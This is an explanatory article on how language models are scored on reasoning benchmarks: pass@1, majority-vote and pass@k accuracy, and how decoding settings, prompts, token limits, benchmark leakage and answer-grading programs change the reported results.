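# Pass@1 and majority-vote (Maj@k) accuracy: what each measures in language-model reasoning tests

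## What the scores are and where they came from

Pass@1 and majority-vote accuracy, usually written Maj@k, are two ways of scoring a language model on problems that have a single checkable answer, such as competition mathematics or multiple-choice science questions. Pass@1 is the accuracy of single answers. For Maj@k, the tester collects k answers to each problem and grades only the most common one. The two scores can be quite different for the same model on the same problems, even when both are calculated correctly. Pass@1 estimates how often a user who asks once will get the right answer. Maj@k estimates how often a user will get it by asking k times and choosing the most common answer, with no other way to tell which answers are right.

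Both scores exist because the way a language model produces text can lead it to give different answers to the same question.

### From tokens to an answer distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A separate rule, the decoding method, then picks one token and adds it to the text. The choice of method strongly affects the output. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) got endless repetition from a model with one method and gibberish from the same model with another.

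The simplest way to choose each token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. The model then produces the same text every time, apart from differences caused by small numerical effects of the hardware. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities, which testers usually adjust first, mainly with two settings.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. The model gives each token a raw score u, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(u/t), where t is the temperature. At t = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and as t approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at t = 1 become about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01 at t = 0.5.

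Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9 and the same four tokens, the first three stay because their probabilities add up to 0.95, and the fourth can no longer occur. Holtzman and colleagues introduced the method because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which are individually rare but together occur often enough to derail a text.

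One odd token matters more on reasoning problems than it would if the model only named its answer, because the model usually writes a chain of thought first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define this as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. In their example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Without intermediate steps, the model answered 27. With them, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The steps help only if they come before the answer. When the model wrote its reasoning afterwards, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, also found that the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter model fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained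 it to give the final answer directly.

A model's answer depends on the text generated before it, and sampling varies that text. A different word early on can start a different line of reasoning, which may end at a different answer, but many lines of reasoning can also end at the same answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) writes the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. The probabilities of all the possible answers make up the model's answer distribution for the problem, and the most probable answer is the modal answer.

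A toy case shows how this works. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 7, and that the model has three ways of opening its solution:

- Opening A has probability 0.4 and always ends at 5.
- Opening B has probability 0.3 and always ends at 7.
- Opening C has probability 0.3 and ends at 7 half the time and at 3 the other half.

The answer probabilities are then 0.45 for 7, which is correct, 0.40 for 5 and 0.15 for 3. Greedy decoding, however, produces 5 because it follows opening A, the most likely single opening. The most probable path may not lead to the most probable answer, because several less likely paths can lead to another answer with a higher total probability.

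The answer distribution also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of opening A rises to about 0.47 and the other two fall to about 0.26 each. The answer 5 then has a probability of about 0.47 and 7 only about 0.40, so the most likely answer is now wrong. Any score that depends on the answer distribution therefore applies only to the model under those settings.

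### The scores on one problem

Suppose the model in the toy case answers the problem five times at its original temperature and gives 7, 7, 5, 5 and 3. Pass@1 and Maj@k each turn these answers into a number between 0 and 1, and the score on a whole test is the mean over all problems.

| Score | What it measures on one problem | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | whether the single greedy answer is correct | 0 |
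| Averaged accuracy (avg@5) | the share of the sampled answers that are correct | 2/5 |
| Maj@5 | whether the most common sampled answer is correct | a tie between 7 and 5 |
| Strict-majority score | whether more than half of the samples are correct | 0 |
| Pass@5, or coverage | whether at least one sample is correct | 1 |

Greedy accuracy has to be measured in a separate run, because you can't tell from random samples, however many you draw, which answer greedy decoding would produce. Averaged accuracy estimates the probability that a sampled answer is correct. In the toy case that probability is 0.45, and the five samples happened to give 0.40.

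The five answers determine every score in the table except the majority vote. 7 and 5 have two votes each, so the result depends on how the tester breaks ties. Choosing the answer that came first gives a score of 1, choosing the smaller number gives 0, and tossing a coin gives 1/2 on average. The vote also depends on which wrong answers appear. If the 3 had been another 5, the vote would have gone to 5 and scored 0. If one of the 5s had been a 2, the vote would have gone to 7 and scored 1. The averaged accuracy would have been 2/5 in both cases.

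"Majority" is a loose word here, because an answer can win without more than half of the votes. Two votes out of five are enough if the other three answers all differ. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, prefer "plurality voting" for this reason. The strict-majority score can never exceed Maj@k, because an answer with more than half of the votes always wins under Maj@k too. Some papers still report the strict-majority score as Maj@k, and others report Maj@k as cons@k or self-consistency.

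Unlike the other scores, Pass@k can be achieved in practice only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the k candidates, which on a mathematics test requires the answer key. It is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that picks one of the k answers, including majority vote.

### The tests

Six tests come up again and again in work on these scores.

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. Its test part has 1,319 problems, by the count in *VinePPO* (2024).
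- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, according to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Its test part has 5,000.
- MATH-500 is a piece of that test part. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and kept the remaining 500 for testing.
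- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, whose February round supplies another 30 problems with short final answers.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the selection: both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts did not. Blind guessing scores 25%.

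The tests differ greatly in size, so one problem counts for 3.3 percentage points on AIME and less than a tenth of a point on GSM8K. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on competitions as soon as they take place, already described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated, meaning they leave little room for progress. Pass@1 and Maj@k took their present form in early work on those two tests, though the results look low today.

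### Where the scores came from

Pass@k comes from code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues adopted it from Kulal and colleagues (2019) to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python. Their test, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems, each with unit tests, small checks that a correct program must pass. A problem counts as solved if any of k generated programs passes all its unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

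Chen and colleagues also changed how one computes the score. Drawing exactly k programs and looking for a success gives a noisy result. They drew n = 200 per problem instead, counted the c correct ones, and worked out how often a random subset of k would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. For the five answers above, n = 5 and c = 2, so pass@2 = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 and pass@3 = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Calculating pass@2 directly from the observed accuracy gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, but Chen and colleagues showed that this method is biased.

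In programming, it is reasonable to measure whether at least one sample is correct, because a programmer with unit tests can run them and keep whatever passes. Without tests, much of the benefit disappears. A version of Codex with further training produced a working program within 100 samples on 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose one program without looking at the tests, by taking the one with the highest average token log-probability, they solved 44.5%.

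Mathematics is normally in that second situation, since there is nothing to run a final answer against. Cobbe and colleagues nevertheless reported an at-least-one score on GSM8K, which they called test@100, along with a single-answer score called test@1. As they trained a model for longer, test@1 kept rising while test@100 fell sharply, because the model grew overconfident and its samples covered fewer possible solutions. To choose among the candidates, they trained a second model, a verifier, to rank them.

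Majority voting selects an answer without a second model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought per problem and kept only the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of the much weaker UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. Plain counting did at least as well as weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its text, which gave PaLM-540B 74.1%.

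To explain the gain, they hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the final answer more than faulty ones do. A gain of that size suggests that this holds for many GSM8K problems, though not necessarily all. If the most common answer to a problem is wrong, the vote will select it anyway. The 56.5% comes from greedy decoding, so the 17.9 points are the gain from replacing one greedy answer with a vote over samples, not the gain over the average accuracy of a single sampled answer.

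A few months later, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported all three kinds of score for one model on the same test. Their paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, presented Minerva, a family of Google models with extra training on mathematical text. They wrote the voting score as maj1@k. On MATH, with four worked examples in the prompt, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 27.6% with one greedy answer, 43.4% with a vote over 256 samples, and 84.5% on pass@256.

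The last two figures differ by 41 points, so on roughly two problems in five the correct answer was among the 256 samples but did not win the vote. Some of this gap reflects luck rather than ability. Lewkowycz and colleagues read cases in which the vote had failed and exactly one sample had the right answer, and estimated that about 30% of those samples had reached it by faulty reasoning, compared with about 8% of correct greedy answers. After removing such cases, they put pass@256 above 68%, still far higher than the majority-vote score. They said that pass@k's counting of such answers as correct was one reason they relied mainly on pass@1 and voting.

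Current models show the same ordering, with smaller gaps. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations to each of 120 recent problems from competitions including AIME and HMMT. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, had the highest single-answer accuracy, averaging 75.56%. It scored 78.33% with a majority vote over all 80 answers and 91.67% on Pass@80. The vote added less than 3 percentage points to its single-answer score, compared with almost 16 for Minerva, though Minerva's gain was measured over a greedy baseline and on a different test.

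### Two meanings of pass@1

With k = 1, the formula of Chen and colleagues reduces to c/n, the share of correct samples, so pass@1 in code generation was an average over many samples from the start. For one of the smaller Codex models, a sampling temperature of 0.2 worked best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The number of samples averaged has varied since. *PythonSaga* (2024) cites StarCoder, a code model whose developers used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a paid interface.

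Early mathematics evaluations instead used one greedy answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues calculated test@1 from a single answer at temperature 0, and Wei and colleagues also decoded greedily. In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues still described one greedy solution per problem as the standard method of evaluation, and they called the result "pass@1".

By 2025, pass@1 was also being used to mean an average over several responses in mathematics tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that one version's "average pass@1" on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and that the same version scored 86.7% with voting. Balunovic and colleagues average four responses to each question to allow for the randomness of the output. This is an understandable precaution on a test of 30 problems, where the score from a single greedy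 run can only change in steps of 3.3 points and one unlucky token may lower it by a whole step.

Greedy accuracy and averaged accuracy measure different things, however. In the toy case greedy accuracy is 0, and averaged accuracy approaches 0.45 as the number of samples grows. More samples will not remove the difference, because greedy accuracy describes a single path through the model's probabilities and averaged accuracy describes all of them. If opening B had been the most likely, greedy accuracy would have been 1, higher than the average. An unexplained "pass@1" in a mathematics paper probably means one greedy answer if the paper is from 2022 and an average if it is from 2025, so anyone putting the two figures in one table should first check which measure each paper used.

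## Setting up a zero-shot math test: prompts, token limits and leaked problems

Two groups can measure greedy accuracy for the same model on the same problems and still get very different results, because they may word the instruction differently, make different choices about using a chat template or worked examples, or set different limits on output length. Each choice changes the answer distribution, so it can move pass@1 and Maj@k together. Hariri and colleagues therefore treat a score as a property of the whole inference set-up, including the prompt template, the length limit and the stopping rule.

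A zero-shot test gives the model only the problem and an instruction, while a few-shot test puts some worked examples before the problem. Zero-shot testing is close to how people use a chat model, but it can fail badly with a base model, which has only been pretrained on large amounts of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it might follow a bare mathematics question with a solution, a list of answer options or a second question.

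### Instructions and chat templates

Much of the evidence concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba with extra pretraining on mathematics. It became the usual starting point for experiments on training models to reason, so several groups have measured it on MATH-500.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared chat templates, which are fixed text with special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Templates often include a standing instruction (the system message). The R1 template, which DeepSeek used in training, describes an assistant that reasons before answering, with tags around each part. The Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a LaTeX box (\boxed{}). They also tried using the question with no template, and giving the model four worked examples. They decoded greedily,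 with a limit of 3,000 tokens.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the template and tested five prompts with different wording. One was a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", which is meaningless filler text. Another came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which found that many recent conclusions in the field did not hold up when re-evaluated. A third came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of models trained by reinforcement learning.

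| Prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen template | 50.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Four worked examples | 61.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Question only, no template | 69.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4 | Shao and colleagues |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | Shao and colleagues |
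| *A Sober Look* prompt | 61.6 | Shao and colleagues |
| SimpleRL-Zoo prompt | 63.2 | Shao and colleagues |
| Filler text before the question | 68.8 | Shao and colleagues |

Every row uses the same weights. The two groups got 50.6 and 49.4 with essentially the same Qwen prompt, so differences between laboratories account for little of the spread. The model solves more than two thirds of the 500 problems when it sees only the question, so its score of zero with the R1 template reflects the template rather than its mathematical ability.

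Templates can help some base models. Liu and colleagues gave six of them 500 questions from the MATH training set and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the format they know best. Giving every model the same prompt may therefore look fair but still favour the models that suit that prompt.

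The share of outputs with a parsable answer explains only part of the large difference in accuracy that Shao and colleagues found between prompts. The *A Sober Look* prompt had the highest share, 93.1%, but only the third-best accuracy. Filler text had 84.1%, and the default prompt 78.9%. If every output that they marked correct was also parsable, the model was right in about 63% of its parsable outputs under the default prompt and about 82% under the filler text. The prompt must have changed the reasoning too, or at least which problems got a parsable answer.

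A prompt can change the style of a model's solutions. Under the default prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in about 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised accuracy by 15.0 points, and by 24.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

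### Worked examples and the ranking of models

Base models are traditionally tested with few-shot prompts, because worked examples show the model both how to reason and where to put the answer. But these prompts don't reliably give the best scores. Liu and colleagues found that on MATH-500, a prompt with four examples scored 11 points higher than the Qwen template but more than 7 points lower than the question alone. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the four-example prompt scored slightly lower than the Qwen template, at 23.8% against 26.5%.

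Changing the prompt or sampling temperature can change how models rank as well as their scores. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions: direct prompting, few-shot prompting, and chain-of-thought prompting at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For each pair of conditions, they computed the Spearman correlation between the two accuracy rankings, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.37 on GSM8K, 0.63 on MATH-500 and 0.49 across all six of their tests.

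These numbers are low for what is supposed to be the same measurement. On GSM8K, about 12 of the 36 model pairs (a third) swapped places between conditions, and the largest move by any one model averaged 3.9 positions out of nine. On MATH-500, a quarter of the pairs swapped places, and the largest move averaged 2.9 positions.

Some of this instability is unsurprising. Direct prompting may leave out the chain of thought, which some models depend on far more than others. An average over all pairs of conditions does not show how much of the disagreement comes from direct prompting. Models with nearly equal scores can also swap places by chance, and two of the nine tied at 63.6% greedy accuracy on MATH-500. Still, the result means that a ranking under one prompt is weak evidence about the ranking under another, at least for small open models like these.

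### The output token limit

Every test run caps the number of tokens per output. An output that reaches the cap stops there, usually before the final answer. If the grading program cannot extract a final answer, it counts the output as an invalid answer and scores it zero.

Token limits vary a good deal. Liu and colleagues allowed 3,000 tokens, while Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, allowed 4,096 on the same test with the same model. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, allowed 2,048 and found that almost all the outputs of one small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached the limit. Lyu could not get a usable measurement of that model and left it out of the main result.

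The share of cut-off outputs is an upper bound on the accuracy lost to the token limit, because some of those outputs would have been wrong anyway. The actual loss may be far smaller. Shao and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and a model stuck in a loop gains nothing from a higher limit. Liu and colleagues traced a length bias in GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and wrong answers grow longer as training proceeds. Many of the outputs that a tight limit cuts off from such a model would therefore be wrong even if they were completed. Rerunning the cut-off outputs with a higher limit shows directly how many come out right.

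A tight token limit can affect the two scores differently. Hariri and colleagues leave invalid answers out of the vote. Under that rule, if 4 of 10 samples are cut off, 4 are correct and 2 are wrong, averaged accuracy is 40%, but the vote still goes to the correct answer, so the cutoffs don't lower Maj@10. The limit can also change the result of the vote if the correct method needs more steps than a tempting wrong one. For example, without a limit, 6 of 10 samples might be correct and 4 might agree on a wrong answer. If the limit cuts off 4 of the 6 correct samples, averaged accuracy drops from 60% to 20%, and the vote goes to the wrong answer by 4 to 2.

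### What to look for in the logs

These faults don't show up in the final score, but a tester who saves the full text of the outputs can find traces of all of them.

| Fault | Trace in the logs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The base model continues the text instead of answering | Outputs open with more of the question, answer options or a new exercise | Compare the bare question, a template and a few worked examples |
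| The limit is too low | The token count equals the limit, and the text breaks off in mid-step with no final answer | Rerun those outputs with a higher limit |
| The model is in a loop | The same string recurs until the limit | Count repeated strings; a higher limit will not help |
| The answer is outside the expected place | The text states an answer, but the box is missing | Read a sample by hand, or use a second extraction program |
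| The template adds its own instruction | The full prompt contains text that the tester did not write | Save the exact text sent to the model |

The last fault is easy to miss because the template of the Qwen2.5-Math models inserts a default system message, which asks for a boxed answer, when the tester supplies none. Shao and colleagues noticed that this happened in the published code of *A Sober Look*, which did not specify a system message. The same default affected two of the model pairs that Lyu tested with a prompt meant to contain no formatting request.

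### When training seems to teach reasoning

A poor prompt distorts results most when researchers compare a model before and after training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards samples several answers to each problem, rewards those that a program finds correct, and adjusts the model to make the rewarded texts more likely. Researchers then compare the trained model with its base model, usually under the prompt they used in training. Training gives the model thousands of chances to adapt to that prompt, which the base model never had.

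Liu and colleagues showed how much the prompt matters by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under three different ones. Before training, its average accuracy on five tests was 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen template and 33.1% with the bare question. Given suitable training problems, all three versions ended at around 40%, so the apparent gain was about 32, 16 or 7 points depending on the prompt. In their account, the wrong template destroys an ability the model already had, and training then rebuilds it.

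Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when trained with rewards that carried little or no information. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 points. Rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, deciding each reward by coin toss raised it by 21.4, and rewarding any output with a filled answer box, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from such rewards, or got worse.

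Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argued that much of this came from incorrectly measured baselines. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported base-model scores well below the official or standardised ones. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did in a proper test. They listed answer format, parsing, temperature, the output limit and the absence of worked examples as the likely causes.

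For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they preferred a baseline of 64.3%, from *A Sober Look*, and pointed to two other papers that reported 64.8% and 63.6%. Training with random rewards took the model to 70.8%, which is 21.4 points above the original baseline of 49.4% but only 6.5 points above 64.3%. Training with the box-only reward took it to 63.2%, the same score the untrained model reached with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt.

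A commenter on the essay fairly objected that a better test might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores, so the trained and untrained models would have to be tested in the same way. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They argued more narrowly that a gain is poor evidence of better reasoning if different inference settings can also produce it. Shao and colleagues say that their findings hold across several prompts. Training on correct answers also reached 78.5%, more than 9 points above the best untrained score in the table of prompts, which counts against a purely prompt-based explanation.

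Lyu tested four pairs of released 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, on multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics. Using scoring programs copied from public test code, Lyu measured an average gain of 22.5 points from training. Lyu then rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer whether or not it is in a box, and the gain shrank to 4.0 points. A change in where the models wrote their answers therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain. In one example, both models correctly chose option B for a runner's average speed, but only the trained model put it in a box.

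The figure should not be applied to mathematics tests. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both versions boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that Lyu's program could read, so this kind of format gain was close to zero. The figure also did not hold for a larger pair of models with 32 billion parameters and a different training method, where the share was 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%).

Outputs with no readable answer still score zero under either program, so if training teaches a model to finish and state an answer, Lyu's method counts the improvement as a gain in answers. In a pilot with a different prompt, one base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, and most of the gain from training came from stating an answer at all. More than a fifth of the outputs under Shao and colleagues' default prompt were unparsable, so the same effect probably explains some of the improvement on MATH-500.

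### Leaked problems

Format cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, and the leading alternative explanations have different implications for the test. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much each update can raise a token's probability, to a proportional increase of 20% in their experiments. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but the limit for a token at 0.85 would be 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping does not restrict that token's rise. Even random rewards therefore reinforce what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes code, which correlates with correct answers, and after training it did so in more than 90% of its solutions. When they turned clipping off, the average gain disappeared.

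Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the MATH-500 problems, so they gave it only the first 60% of each problem's text and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. In their example, Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

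The model completed none of the 100 problems in LiveMathBench, a set released after the model. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 make a closer comparison because they are the same contest a year apart. Given the first 60% of the text, the model completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. Given 80%, it completed 17 from 2024 and 5 from 2025, but Llama-3.1-8B also completed 4 and 3, presumably because AIME problems often end with a stock phrase. A completion test needs a second model or a newer set of problems for comparison, to show how much a model can guess.

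The gains from training show the same split by date. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised scores on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, while on AIME 2025 the rewards other than correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the completion test.

To avoid leakage, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in anyone's training data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards damaged the model. The researchers conclude that leakage is the main cause of the earlier gains. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in subject as well as in being unseen, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long arithmetic.

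Later work has complicated both accounts. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a model of how spurious rewards can help without leakage. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains from such rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle for a Llama model that almost never writes code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), however, traces the gains to shortcuts inside the network that retrieve memorised answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two training stages of one OLMo model received the same outputs and the same random rewards but improved by different amounts, so the quality of the sampled outputs cannot fully explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, calls the question open.

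The evidence that the model had memorized MATH-500 holds whichever explanation of the training gains is right, and it matters more to a tester than the dispute does. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) recommend comparing older tests with newer ones and repeating any result on models outside the Qwen family. MathArena uses brand-new competitions for the same purpose. A set of problems stays clean only for models whose training data predates it, so a test that was new last year may be useless for this year's model.

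Majority voting doesn't protect against leakage, because it counts recalled answers the same as reasoned ones, and it can make the effect of leakage larger. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.30 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.40. The vote over many samples would be wrong. If the problem has leaked and the model recalls the answer in one sample out of five, reasoning as before in the rest, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44, and that of the wrong one falls to 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. Average accuracy on this problem rises by 14 points, while Maj@k, with enough samples, goes from 0 to 1.

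### Saturated tests

Leakage and real progress both push scores on old tests toward 100%. Models have improved a great deal since MathArena's developers called GSM8K and MATH largely saturated. Once the strongest models solve nearly every problem, the test cannot separate them. If two models score 98% and 99% on MATH-500, they differ by only five problems, and a few errors in the answer key could produce or hide that difference.

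Majority voting pushes high scores even closer together. If two models answer each problem correctly with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, their average accuracies differ by 10 points. With 15 votes per problem, the majority answer is correct on 99.6% of problems for the first model and more than 99.99% for the second, even if all the wrong answers agree. The difference is then less than half a point, or about two problems on a test of 500.

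Problems vary in difficulty, and on some of them a model's most common answer is wrong. These problems keep Maj@k below 100%, however many samples the tester draws. An incorrect answer key has the same effect, because a model that solves the problem correctly every time still loses the point under both scores. When scores are already near the maximum, only harder problems can restore room to measure improvement.

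## Extracting and matching final answers

A suitable prompt and a generous token limit get most models to state an answer. A grading program still has to find that answer in the text and decide whether it matches the key. This usually takes four steps:

1. Extraction locates the final answer, for example the contents of the last LaTeX box or the text after "Answer:".
2. Normalisation removes differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs, a final full stop, or \dfrac in place of \frac.
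3. An equivalence test decides whether the result equals the key even if the two look different, as 1/2, 0.5 and \frac{1}{2} do.
4. If extraction finds nothing usable, the program marks the output as an invalid answer.

The choice of how to extract and match answers can change a score by tens of points with no change to the model. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post, describes a test in which Qwen3 models answered each MATH-500 problem eight times and three programs graded the same outputs. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the models had been trained to box their answers and often gave only the box. The first program looked for the "Answer:" line and compared strings after normalisation. The second also accepted a boxed answer. The third was Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checker that tests whether two expressions are mathematically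 equal.

| Grading program | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) | Qwen3-8B trained to be brief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, string comparison | 18.55 | 35.05 | 84.97 |
| "Answer:" line or box, string comparison | 78.15 | 71.73 | 85.70 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 94.53 | 93.00 |

For Qwen3-8B, accepting boxed answers added 59.6 points, and switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2. The post attributes the 18.2 points to equivalent forms, such as 2√2 where the key has √8, though Math-Verify also extracts answers differently. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers, the switch added only 1 to 3 points.

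The choice of grading program also changes comparisons between models. Qwen3-14B leads Qwen3-8B by 16.5 points in the top row and trails it in the other two. Training the smaller model to write shorter solutions seems to raise its accuracy by 66 points or lower it by 3, depending on the program. The 3-point drop itself comes mostly from a grading error. The trained model more often gave an "Answer:" line without a box, and Math-Verify's default settings miss such lines when the answer is something like a name or a letter. A second search for those lines recovered 3.2 points for the trained model and at most 0.7 for the original.

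### String rules, symbolic checkers and model graders

String rules are fast and predictable, but no list of them covers every way to write an expression. A symbolic checker instead turns both answers into algebraic objects. Math-Verify searches the output with patterns ordered from most specific to most general and gives priority to the last match. It converts the match into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It then compares this expression with the key as a string, as an algebraic structure and as a number within a set precision. It can also check whether the difference between the two simplifies to zero.

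Hugging Face used the Math-Verify checker to correct its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The ranking's mathematics test had 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems, and models had to finish with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old grading program found no answer in "So it's \frac{1}{9}" and did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3. According to *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), regrading all 3,751 submitted models raised scores by an average of 4.66 points, or 61 problems, and changed the top 20 substantially. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old program could not read.

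A symbolic checker's results depend heavily on its settings. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote answer keys without changing their meaning and counted how many of the rewrites each of four checkers accepted. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% with its LaTeX settings and 53.8% when restricted to plain expressions, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. A string normaliser from DeepSeek accepted 95.2%, but about half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, which favours a program built to clean up strings. With the LaTeX settings, such changes caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures, and a final full stop could make it reject a correct answer. Models don't write answers in these forms equally often, so the percentages do not show how much accuracy a real test would lose.

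String rules and symbolic checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them, including Math-Verify, on outputs from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated, so using the same checker as models improve may understate their progress.

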